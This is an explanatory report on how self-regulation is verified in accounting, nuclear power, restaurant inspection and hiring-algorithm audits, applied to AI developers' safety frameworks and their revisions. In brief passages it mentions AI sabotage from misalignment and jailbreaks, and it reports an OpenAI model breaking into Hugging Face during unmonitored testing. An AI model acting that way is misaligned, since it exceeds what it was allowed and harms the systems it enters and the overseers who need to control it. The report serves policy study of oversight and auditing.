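# Precedents for verifying corporate self-regulation in finance, nuclear power and product safety, and what they offer for AI developers

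## What does it take to check a company that polices itself?

Under self-regulation, a company or an industry sets rules for its own conduct, or enforces them, instead of leaving both jobs to government. This is common. Companies keep their own accounts, nuclear operators run their own safety programmes, and manufacturers test their own products. Outsiders also check this work. Accountants audit the accounts, government inspectors and engineers from rival plants review the safety programmes, and outside laboratories test the products. Developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now regulate much of their own conduct too, under safety frameworks that they write and publish, but the outside checks on them are new.

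A company knows whether it kept its promises, but outsiders mostly do not. The company gains if they believe it did, because customers buy and regulators hold off. As long as nobody can tell a false assurance from a true one, both bring the same rewards, but a true one requires real testing, which takes staff, money and sometimes a delayed release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* of adverse selection, in which careful sellers lose out because buyers cannot distinguish them from careless ones. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may know little more than the public about whether a developer follows its own framework.

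### The five parts of a check

Any arrangement for checking such a company needs a claim, a standard, access to evidence, a verifier and a consequence.

The claim must be a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "we tested this model for its ability to help build a biological weapon before we released it", rather than "we take safety seriously". Claims about the past are easier to check than promises. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary technical standards, has a separate term for each kind of check. Its vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines "verification" as confirming the truth of a claim about something that has already happened, and "validation" as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Checking a developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model is closer to validation until the developer has such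 a model.

The standard is what the verifier measures the claim against. Access covers the records, premises, systems and people that the verifier can reach. A company may have honest reasons to resist giving access, because third parties can be a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. Verifiers need enough skill to understand the evidence and enough independence from the company to report what they find. The consequence is what happens after a good or a bad finding. It can have an effect before the check takes place, because people who expect a check tend to do the job better.

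Accountants refuse to start work if some of these parts are missing. Their international standard for checking anything other than past financial results is ISAE 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants adopted and published as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Under it, a practitioner may accept a job only if suitable criteria exist and will be available to the intended readers, and if the practitioner expects to get the necessary evidence and will give the conclusion in a written report. If a client restricts the work so tightly that the practitioner foresees reaching no conclusion, the practitioner must turn the job down unless a law requires it. These conditions don't include consequences, which have to come from investors, regulators, customers or courts.

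New York City's restaurant grading system has all five parts at the scale of one kitchen. By opening, a restaurant in effect claims that it meets the city's health code. The standard is a list of violations, each with points attached, and the New York City Health Department's rules allow inspectors to give points only for violations on the list. A public health hazard, such as food at the wrong temperature, scores at least 7 points, a critical violation at least 5 and a general violation at least 2. Worse cases score more. For example, one contaminated item of food scores 7 points, while four or more score 10. A total of 13 or less earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C, according to the department's *How We Score and Grade*.

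The inspector visits unannounced at least once a year, at any time when the restaurant is open or staff are receiving or preparing food. The inspector works for the city, so the restaurant neither picks nor pays the verifier, though an owner who disagrees can argue the case before a separate city tribunal, the Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH). The restaurant must post its grade where customers can see it. OATH's *Information for Restaurant Owners* lists fines of $200 to $2,000 per violation, with higher fines for repeat offenders. Under the schedule in the New York City Health Department's *Food Service Establishments*, a kitchen with a good first score waits 11 to 13 months for its next round of inspection, while one with 28 points or more waits only 3 to 5 months. The city can also close a restaurant over a hazard that staff cannot correct on the spot.

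Even so, Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, concluded in 2012 that New York's grades were unreliable because its inspectors differed so much from one another (mentioned in Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*).

### Audit, inspection, peer review, monitoring and certification

People use these words loosely, and several of them could describe the same factory visit. In practice, the checks differ in who starts them, who sees the result and what follows from it.

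| | Who starts it | Who sees the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The company hires an auditor, often because a law obliges it to | Owners, lenders and often the public read a short opinion; the auditor's working papers stay private | Readers decide how far to rely on the company's statement |
| Inspection | A government agency, sometimes without notice | The agency, which may publish its findings | Orders to fix faults, fines or closure |
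| Peer review | An industry body, on a schedule that its members accept | Mainly the company and the industry body | Pressure from the other members |
| Monitoring | A court or the authorities, usually after the company has broken the law | The company and the authorities; the public often sees little | The authorities decide whether the company has met its terms |
| Certification | A company that wants to sell a product or reassure its customers | Anyone can see the certificate; the file behind it stays private | The company can sell the product or use the mark while the certificate lasts |

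ISO instead distinguishes these checks by method. In an audit, the checker sets the requirements beforehand, then gathers evidence to see how far the company meets them. An inspector may also use professional judgement to check against general requirements. Certification is an independent body's final statement that the requirements have been shown to be met. ISO adds that this statement does not by itself give a legal guarantee. The categories overlap. New York's restaurant scheme, for example, begins as an inspection and ends with something that customers read as a certificate.

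What employees tell a verifier is affected by who will see the findings. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers, but that they may also censor themselves. Keeping the findings private probably encourages candour, but it leaves the public with little information. Industries have balanced candour against public disclosure in quite different ways.

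### Who the verifier is, and how sure it can be

ISO classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A first-party check is done by the company itself. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a customer examining a supplier. A third-party check is done by a person or organization that is independent of the company and has no user's interest in the result.

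Under these definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control still performs a first-party check, so hiring one does not make a review independent. ISO places regulators that protect consumers in the second-party group because they represent users, although in ordinary speech a government inspector is clearly an outsider. ISO also separates independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A verifier can have one without the other. For example, an auditor that no company controls may not be impartial if it hopes to win next year's contract.

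Verifiers also differ in how much work they do before reaching a conclusion. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, and both depend on engagement risk, the chance that the practitioner approves a statement containing a material error (one serious enough to matter to its readers). For *reasonable assurance*, which is high but short of certainty, the practitioner works until that risk is acceptably low and then gives a positive opinion that the statement is sound. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error.

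The extra work is mostly on internal controls, a company's procedures for preventing or catching errors and breaches. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking the staff responsible. If the conclusion relies on those controls, the practitioner must also test whether they work. For limited assurance, the practitioner only has to consider the process the company used to prepare its statement, and investigate further if something looks wrong.

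Suppose an AI developer says it ran all the tests its framework requires before releasing a model. A reviewer giving limited assurance might read the test reports, interview the team and follow up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would probably also want the original logs, a rerun of some of the tests, and proof that the release system would have blocked a model with missing test results. Both reviewers could issue a clean report, and a reader who skipped the wording would not know how much the two reviews differed.

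Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the low end, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the top they could rule out significant deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible.

### Compliance and adequacy

A verifier can be confident that a company followed its rules without knowing whether the rules were any good. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company does what its framework commits it to, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risk. A developer might run every test it promised and still miss a dangerous ability because none of the tests covered it. Another might breach its framework by skipping a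 promised test, but endanger nobody because the model is harmless. Compliance is easier to check because the company has already written down the standard. To judge adequacy, the verifier needs a view of how much risk is acceptable and what would reduce it, and experts disagree about both for AI.

Restaurant grading is a warning that better inspection scores may not mean less illness. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 percent. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted grading. Ho and colleagues did not challenge the finding on scores, but they re-examined the illness figures using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 instead of the original five years. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California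 before grading began, and admissions dropped across the region as it faded. The original method showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied by defending their result using comparisons with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California.

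The New York figures are a little more encouraging. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) reports that after the city began posting grades in 2010, *Salmonella* infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. But the city changed the frequency of inspections and the risk of fines at the same time, and in a separate comparison infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties (7.5 percent a year) as in the city (8.8 percent). Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters from outside the city benefited from its cleaner kitchens, though a regional cause unrelated to grading would also fit the numbers. So kitchens appear to have become more compliant in both cities, but it is still unclear how many people this kept out of hospital.

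### What AI developers promise, and what outsiders can see

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer names the severe risks it will test for and commits to certain steps if a system reaches a given threshold. The risks are usually catastrophic, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. The steps include stronger safeguards against misuse, tighter security against model theft and, in some cases, withholding the system. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with such a document in May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

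Of the five parts, a framework supplies the claim and at least a rough standard. It does not by itself provide access to evidence, a verifier or a consequence for a breach, although Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had by then committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance.

An outsider without access can check very little. Anyone can test a public product, but a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally. Published test results seldom include the exact test conditions, and Brundage and colleagues observe that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could itself help them make one, and a full description of a company's defences could help a thief. Companies that give assessors access usually do so under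 individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessor publishes. The systems also change so often that a correct finding may be out of date within weeks.

Conditional promises are especially hard to check. If a developer promises to act once a model crosses a threshold, and then announces nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the model stayed below the threshold, the developer tested it badly, or the developer saw it cross the threshold and carried on anyway.

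External auditing of such promises is now being arranged in the United States. California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk practices but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) finds the same approach in New York and Illinois. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire an external auditor of model safety by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. President Trump had described the accord in September as "self-policing", as quoted in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

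## What has to be written down before compliance can be checked?

An auditor that OpenAI or Google hires under the White House accord will need a codified standard, a written set of requirements specific enough that two competent auditors would usually reach the same finding. The company then knows in advance which records to keep, and an outsider can show that an auditor was too lenient.

Without a written list, nobody can tell an inspector's mistake from a difference of opinion. Inspectors can still disagree when they have one, as New York's restaurant inspections showed.

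### Who writes the standard

In most established fields, the company under review cannot write or change the whole standard alone.

| Subject of the check | Standard | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Accounting principles | The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognizes |
| Audits of listed companies | Auditing standards | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with SEC approval |
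| Internal controls over accounts | The COSO framework | Five US associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives |
| Safety-related work at nuclear plants | 18 quality assurance criteria in federal regulations | The federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Running of nuclear plants | Performance objectives and criteria | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the operators' own body |
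| Conduct of securities brokers | The rulebook of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | FINRA, an industry body that needs SEC approval for most changes |
| Products | Test standards | Committees of manufacturers, laboratories, users and officials |
| Corporate compliance programmes | Seven criteria in the US Sentencing Guidelines | The US Sentencing Commission, an agency of the federal courts |

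Accounting has one set of standards for the company and another for its auditor. A company prepares its accounts under accounting principles, which settle questions such as when to count a sale as revenue. The auditor follows auditing standards, which govern how much evidence to collect and how to report on it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between AI standards, which define what systems and their vendors must do, and AI audit standards, which define how to conduct the audit. An AI developer's safety framework covers its own duties and mostly leaves open how much checking is enough.

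COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, published its framework for internal controls in 1992 and revised it in 2013. Its 17 principles are general. One is that a company should hold people accountable for their control duties. Each company chooses detailed controls to satisfy the principles, and auditors then test those controls. SEC rules require managers to judge their controls over financial reporting against a recognized framework that has been open to public comment, so a chief executive can't pass by inventing a framework that the company already meets.

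Nuclear operators write much of their own standard. Federal criteria require each operator to have written procedures for work that affects safety and to follow them, so an operator that ignores its own procedure breaks federal rules, even though no official wrote that procedure. INPO evaluates plants against objectives set above the legal minimum.

Industry helps set several of these standards. Manufacturers sit on product standards committees, and brokers help govern FINRA, but a single broker cannot rewrite a FINRA rule after breaking it.

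### Detailed rules and broad principles

FINRA gives brokers 30 calendar days to report certain events, such as a finding that they violated securities law. A clerk could check whether a broker met that deadline. The standard in the Sentencing Guidelines is instead whether a company took "reasonable steps" to ensure that people followed its compliance programme. Someone has to judge what was reasonable for a company of that size and type, but the same standard can apply to a bank, a hospital or an industry that did not exist when the Commission wrote it.

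A company can obey a detailed rule and still defeat its purpose. Before its collapse in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers often raised cash by handing over securities and agreeing to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat such a deal as a loan. Lehman reasoned that under the accounting rule then in force it could record a sale if the securities were worth at least 105 percent of the cash. It made these deals just before the end of a quarter and used the cash to pay down other debts. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the deals had removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet that investors saw for the second quarter of 2008. His criticism did not depend on whether Lehman had broken the accounting rule.

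Fixed tests for AI systems have a similar weakness, since a developer may see the questions beforehand. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers without the public knowing. Even if a developer never trains on such questions, it can use them to choose between versions of a model, which makes the result unreliable.

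Broad principles leave findings open to argument, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic has met this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The policy defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one year, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double speed. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI assistance, and the company may count progress that it merely expects.

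People have already disagreed about whether this threshold has been met. The research group METR examined the evidence on Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met it, on the basis of "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). All these statements could be honest, and a compliance reviewer would struggle to call any of them a breach.

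Developers have nevertheless been moving towards principles. Anthropic used to list the controls it would require at future levels of capability, but now finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make. It accepts that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, similarly presents a full safety case (a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough) as a goal. It describes a framework for codifying OpenAI's practices as still in progress.

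### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

A precise rule can also fail because it covers too little. New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

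Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require tests for bias by age or disability. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define roughly as tools whose output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. In practice, the employer decides whether its own tool meets that definition.

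*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The search couldn't show how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer that posted nothing might have had no automated hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition.

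The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025. The responsible city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. So the law codified the arithmetic well but not the duty to do it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

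### One sentence from a framework, worked through

A sentence in Anthropic's policy has the same gap. For models it uses internally, whether or not it has released them, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis "within 30 days of determining" that a model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has already analysed publicly. These are risks from automated research and from high-stakes misalignment, in which an AI system might sabotage important work.

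Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a commitment like this. The reviewer can grade the framework as written, turn it into a set of controls, or grade the maturity of the process behind it.

A reviewer can check the sentence as written with little work, by counting the days between the determination and publication, and the public can easily match the result to the promise. But the deadline runs only from Anthropic's determination, so Anthropic can't miss it if it never makes one. FINRA's reporting rule avoids this problem by starting its 30 days when the broker "knows or should have known" of the event.

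To build a control framework, the company or a firm that it hires first states an objective for each commitment, and then lists specific controls that serve it. The reviewer tests a random selection and notes any deviations. For this sentence, the objective might be that Anthropic promptly tells the public about any unusually risky model in internal use. One control could look like this:

| Part of the control | Possible wording |
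|---|---|
| Trigger | An employee outside the testing team gains access to a new model. A decision on whether its risks significantly exceed earlier ones is due within 7 days. If the answer is yes, the 30 days run from the decision or from day 7, whichever comes first. |
| Responsible person | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or a named deputy, signs the decision. |
| Record | An automatic log of when employees gained access to each model; the signed decision, with test results and reasons; the dated public analysis. |
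| Exception | A model in the log with no decision; a decision after day 7; a decision without reasons; an analysis after the deadline. |

Only the 30-day limit and the officer come from Anthropic's policy. The rest is illustrative, but it changes what a reviewer would find. Suppose employees gain access to three models on March 1. The officer decides on March 5 that Model A is significantly riskier than its predecessors, and the analysis appears 28 days later, on April 2. Model A passes under both the policy sentence as written and the control. The officer reaches the same decision about Model B on April 20, and the analysis appears on May 10. Anthropic has kept its promise as written, with 10 days to spare. Under the control, the decision was due on March 8 and the analysis on April 7, so the reviewer records two exceptions. Nobody ever makes a decision about Model C. The reviewer has nothing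 to check under the sentence as written, but under the control can find the exception by comparing the access log with the file of decisions.

The control doesn't settle what "significantly exceed" means. A reviewer can confirm that the officer gave reasons and had test results, but another expert might have decided differently. Anthropic could replace the phrase with a score on a named test, but people could then game the rule. Homewood and colleagues add that controls cost money to write and may be too rigid to keep up with new risks.

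Under the process option, the reviewer rates the company's way of identifying risky models on a five-level scale. At level 1, staff might notice such models haphazardly. At level 2, they would follow a documented routine. At level 3, a common target, they would follow a fully defined process every time and measure how well it worked, perhaps by tracking the days between first access and decision. Level 4 adds improvement based on data, and level 5 adds independent confirmation that the process is among the best. The scale encourages a company to keep improving, but one that reaches level 3 could still publish an analysis late. Homewood and colleagues note that process scales are rarely used to assess compliance, and none of the three review packages they suggest to developers includes one. The cheapest package uses the framework as written, and the other two use controls.

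Anthropic has promised an outside compliance review about once a year. It will cover procedure rather than substantive outcomes, so reviewers should be able to check a statement that includes a date.

### When a company revises its own standard

A developer that writes its own framework can also change it. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes affect what a reviewer could count as a breach.

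In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic reported the lapse itself and may well be right about the longer interval, but it also set the new deadline itself.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes protection against model theft. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to cover. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around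 the model's safeguards) than through theft. The change took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4. A reviewer checking compliance against the new text could not have faulted the company for lacking protections that only the old text required.

The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the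 company no longer commits to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had changed requirements when they were inconvenient. Both descriptions fit parts of the record. Anthropic now has to publish risk reports every three to six months and disclose that it has made redactions, which gives a reviewer more to check. But the promise that mattered most to outsiders is now weaker, and a compliance review would not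 show this because it compares the company's conduct with the current text.

Developers can also tighten their rules after a failure. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and after another model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models above a given capability level, which takes about 20 percent more computing. A reviewer could check that rule far more easily than a general promise to be vigilant.

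A few precautions would make it easier to police a company's changes to its own rules. The reviewer could judge each decision against the version in force that day, and report any breach that a later version would have excused. Anthropic already publishes each new version by its effective date, with a log of the changes. Its board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold it to its mission. But no outside authority has to approve them, whereas the SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules.

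### Proposals for an AI audit standards board

Anthropic itself says that third parties should probably decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board to maintain the standards those third parties would use. They think that standards written by industry lack credibility and that government regulation tends to go out of date. A fixed standard would also go out of date. They point out that an audit designed for the original ChatGPT would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had changed both the underlying model and the ways of using it. Outside tools can also raise the risk, since a model that is harmless today could help someone make a weapon once better software for biological design exists.

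Manheim and colleagues want audits to go beyond testing finished models and examine the whole development process, including the training data and the predictions developers make before training. They also want the board they propose to promote a safety culture like that in aviation and nuclear power. They cite accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and drug safety as fields where an independent body keeps standards from merely reflecting industry practice.

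Such a board would stop a developer from changing the standards it is judged by, but it would need experts, and many of the people who best understand these systems work for the developers or hope to. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured standard-setters in other industries. A board would also have to choose between detailed rules and broad principles, in a field where even the definition of a dangerous threshold has changed several times in a year. California faces a similar choice about how detailed developers' frameworks should be as it implements its frontier AI law. The Carnegie Endowment report lists this among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

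## How do an audit and an executive's signature make company accounts believable?

Large American companies have had to submit their accounts to an outside check for about 90 years. Before 1933, federal law did not require companies to hire an auditor. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling new securities to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and allowed it to require audited annual reports from companies already listed on a stock exchange.

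Congress considered having government auditors check company accounts. Arthur Carter, who led the New York State accountants' society, argued at a Senate hearing in 1933 that private accountants should do it. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the accountants, and Carter replied, "Our conscience."

### Accepting the client and deciding which errors matter

Suppose an audit firm is considering a new client, a maker of kitchen equipment that expects to report a pre-tax profit of $100 million from 10,000 sales. The firm asks the previous auditor about the managers' honesty and looks for ties that would compromise its independence, such as a partner who owns the client's shares. Large firms can miss such ties. Unpaid fees, financial relationships and employment relationships were among the most common independence problems in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026).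 Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the lead auditor must also look into the independence of any other audit firms that will do part of the work. The client pays for the audit, which creates another conflict of interest.

The auditor then sets materiality, the size of error that would probably matter to a reasonable investor. A common starting point is 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which here comes to $5 million. The auditor uses a lower figure for individual accounts, perhaps $3 million, because several smaller errors could add up to a material one. But SEC staff warned in 1999 that even a small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts.

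### Assessing the risk

The auditor next works out where a material error is most likely. An account contains several claims, which auditors call assertions. The sales figure, for example, implies that the sales happened, that they belong in this year and that the amounts are right. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines three risks for each assertion:

- *Inherent risk* is the chance of a material error before anyone considers the company's controls. It is higher for a complicated estimate than for a simple cash purchase.
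- *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch such an error in time.
- *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it as well.

Together they determine audit risk, the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. The standard describes the relationship in words, but auditors usually teach it as a multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

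The auditor can't change the company's inherent risk or control risk, only assess them, and then does enough testing to bring detection risk down to the level needed. If the target for audit risk is 5 percent, the sums look like this:

| | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk the auditor can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account, strong controls | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Difficult account, moderate controls | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
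| Difficult account, no reliance on controls | 80% | 100% | 6.25% |

In the middle row, inherent and control risk multiply to 40 percent, so a 5 percent audit risk target allows a detection risk of 5 divided by 40, or 12.5 percent. A wrong assessment can push the real audit risk well above the target. Suppose the auditor puts control risk for the difficult account at 20 percent. The acceptable detection risk is then 31.25 percent, so the auditor does relatively little testing. If the controls in fact don't work at all, the real audit risk is 0.8 × 1 × 0.3125, or 25 percent, five times the target.

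These percentages are judgements, and many auditors use "high", "medium" and "low" instead. Multiplying the percentages assumes that the risks are independent, which they often aren't in a fraud. For example, a finance chief who overrides the controls can also forge the documents that the auditor later inspects.

### Testing the controls

The kitchen equipment company requires a clerk to match every invoice to a delivery record before anyone books the sale. The auditor first checks that this control, if followed, would catch an invented sale, and then draws a random sample of the year's sales to see whether the clerk did the matching.

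If an auditor checks a sample of 59 sales and finds no deviations, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the clerk skipped the check on less than about 5 percent of all sales. If the clerk had skipped it on 5 percent, each sampled sale would have a 95 percent chance of looking fine, and the chance that all 59 looked fine would be about 4.8 percent (0.95^59). A higher deviation rate would make a clean sample even less likely. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1 percent, above the 5 percent allowed for 95 percent confidence. If the auditor finds one deviation among the 59, the upper limit on the deviation rate rises to about 7.8 percent, and the auditor has to enlarge the sample or rely less on the control.

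Random sampling works for routine lapses but is poor at finding a single fraud. One invented sale among 10,000 has only a 0.6 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 59, so auditors also deliberately check large or unusual transactions.

Auditors sometimes test too little. PCAOB inspectors found that in one audit, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue. They also found that Deloitte's sample of revenue for one unit was too small.

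### Checking balances against outside evidence

Good controls reduce how much testing remains, but the auditor still tests the figures themselves, where possible with evidence that the company did not produce. The auditor might write to customers to ask how much they owe, watch staff count the stock in a warehouse, or look for customers' payments after the year's end. The auditor sends the letters and receives the replies directly, because a dishonest manager could otherwise forge them. A new PCAOB standard on these confirmations applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Under this standard, an auditor checking cash held at a bank should get confirmation from the bank or see the bank's own records directly.

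The risk assessment determines how much of this the auditor does. If 5 percent of invoices were wrong, a random sample of 41 would miss all of them about 12 percent of the time, which is just within the 12.5 percent allowed in the middle row of the table. An auditor who did not rely on the company's controls would need a sample of 55. Auditors often weight the sample by value, so that a $1 million invoice is more likely to be chosen than a $1,000 one.

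### What the opinion promises

At the end of the audit, the auditor adds up the errors and asks the company to correct them. If the remaining errors are immaterial and the evidence is sufficient, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion, stating that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular problem. The auditor gives an adverse opinion if it concludes that the accounts as a whole are misleading, and a disclaimer if it could not get enough evidence to decide.

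An unqualified opinion gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. SEC staff stress the auditor's responsibility for fraud in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, which warns auditors against concentrating on honest errors and overlooking signs of deception. The opinion doesn't guarantee that every figure is right, that nobody stole a few thousand dollars or that the shares are a good investment. US auditors also don't have to publish the materiality threshold, so investors in the kitchen equipment company would not learn that the auditor had treated a $4 million error as probably tolerable.

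### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after publishing false accounts that their auditors had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors and placed new duties on companies.

| Section | Who acts | What they must state | Main consequences |
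|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief, every quarter | They have read the report and, as far as they know, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They are responsible for controls over reporting, have evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls. | Civil action by the SEC |
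| 404(a) | Management, every year | Whether internal controls over financial reporting are effective | Managers can't call the controls effective if there is a material weakness |
| 404(b) | The auditor of a larger company, every year | The auditor's own opinion on those controls | Investors may see an adverse opinion |
| 906 | Chief executive and finance chief, with each periodic report that contains accounts | The report fully complies with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects | Fines and prison |

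An officer who signs the section 906 statement knowing that the report does not meet the section's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An honest mistake is not a crime under either provision.

Civil liability is broader. Carter Ledyard's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) explains that the SEC can use a false section 302 certificate as evidence that an officer is unfit to run a public company, which can help it get the person barred from such posts. In Justia's *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC can sue officers for certifying false statements, and not only for failing to file a certificate. The court also ruled that, under section 304, officers may have to repay bonuses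 and profits from selling company shares after the company corrects its accounts because of misconduct, even if the misconduct was someone else's.

Section 404(b) also changed the audit by requiring auditors to give an opinion on a company's controls as well as its accounts. They therefore have to test controls that they could have skipped in an audit of the accounts alone by doing more testing of the figures.

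### Signatures below the chief executive

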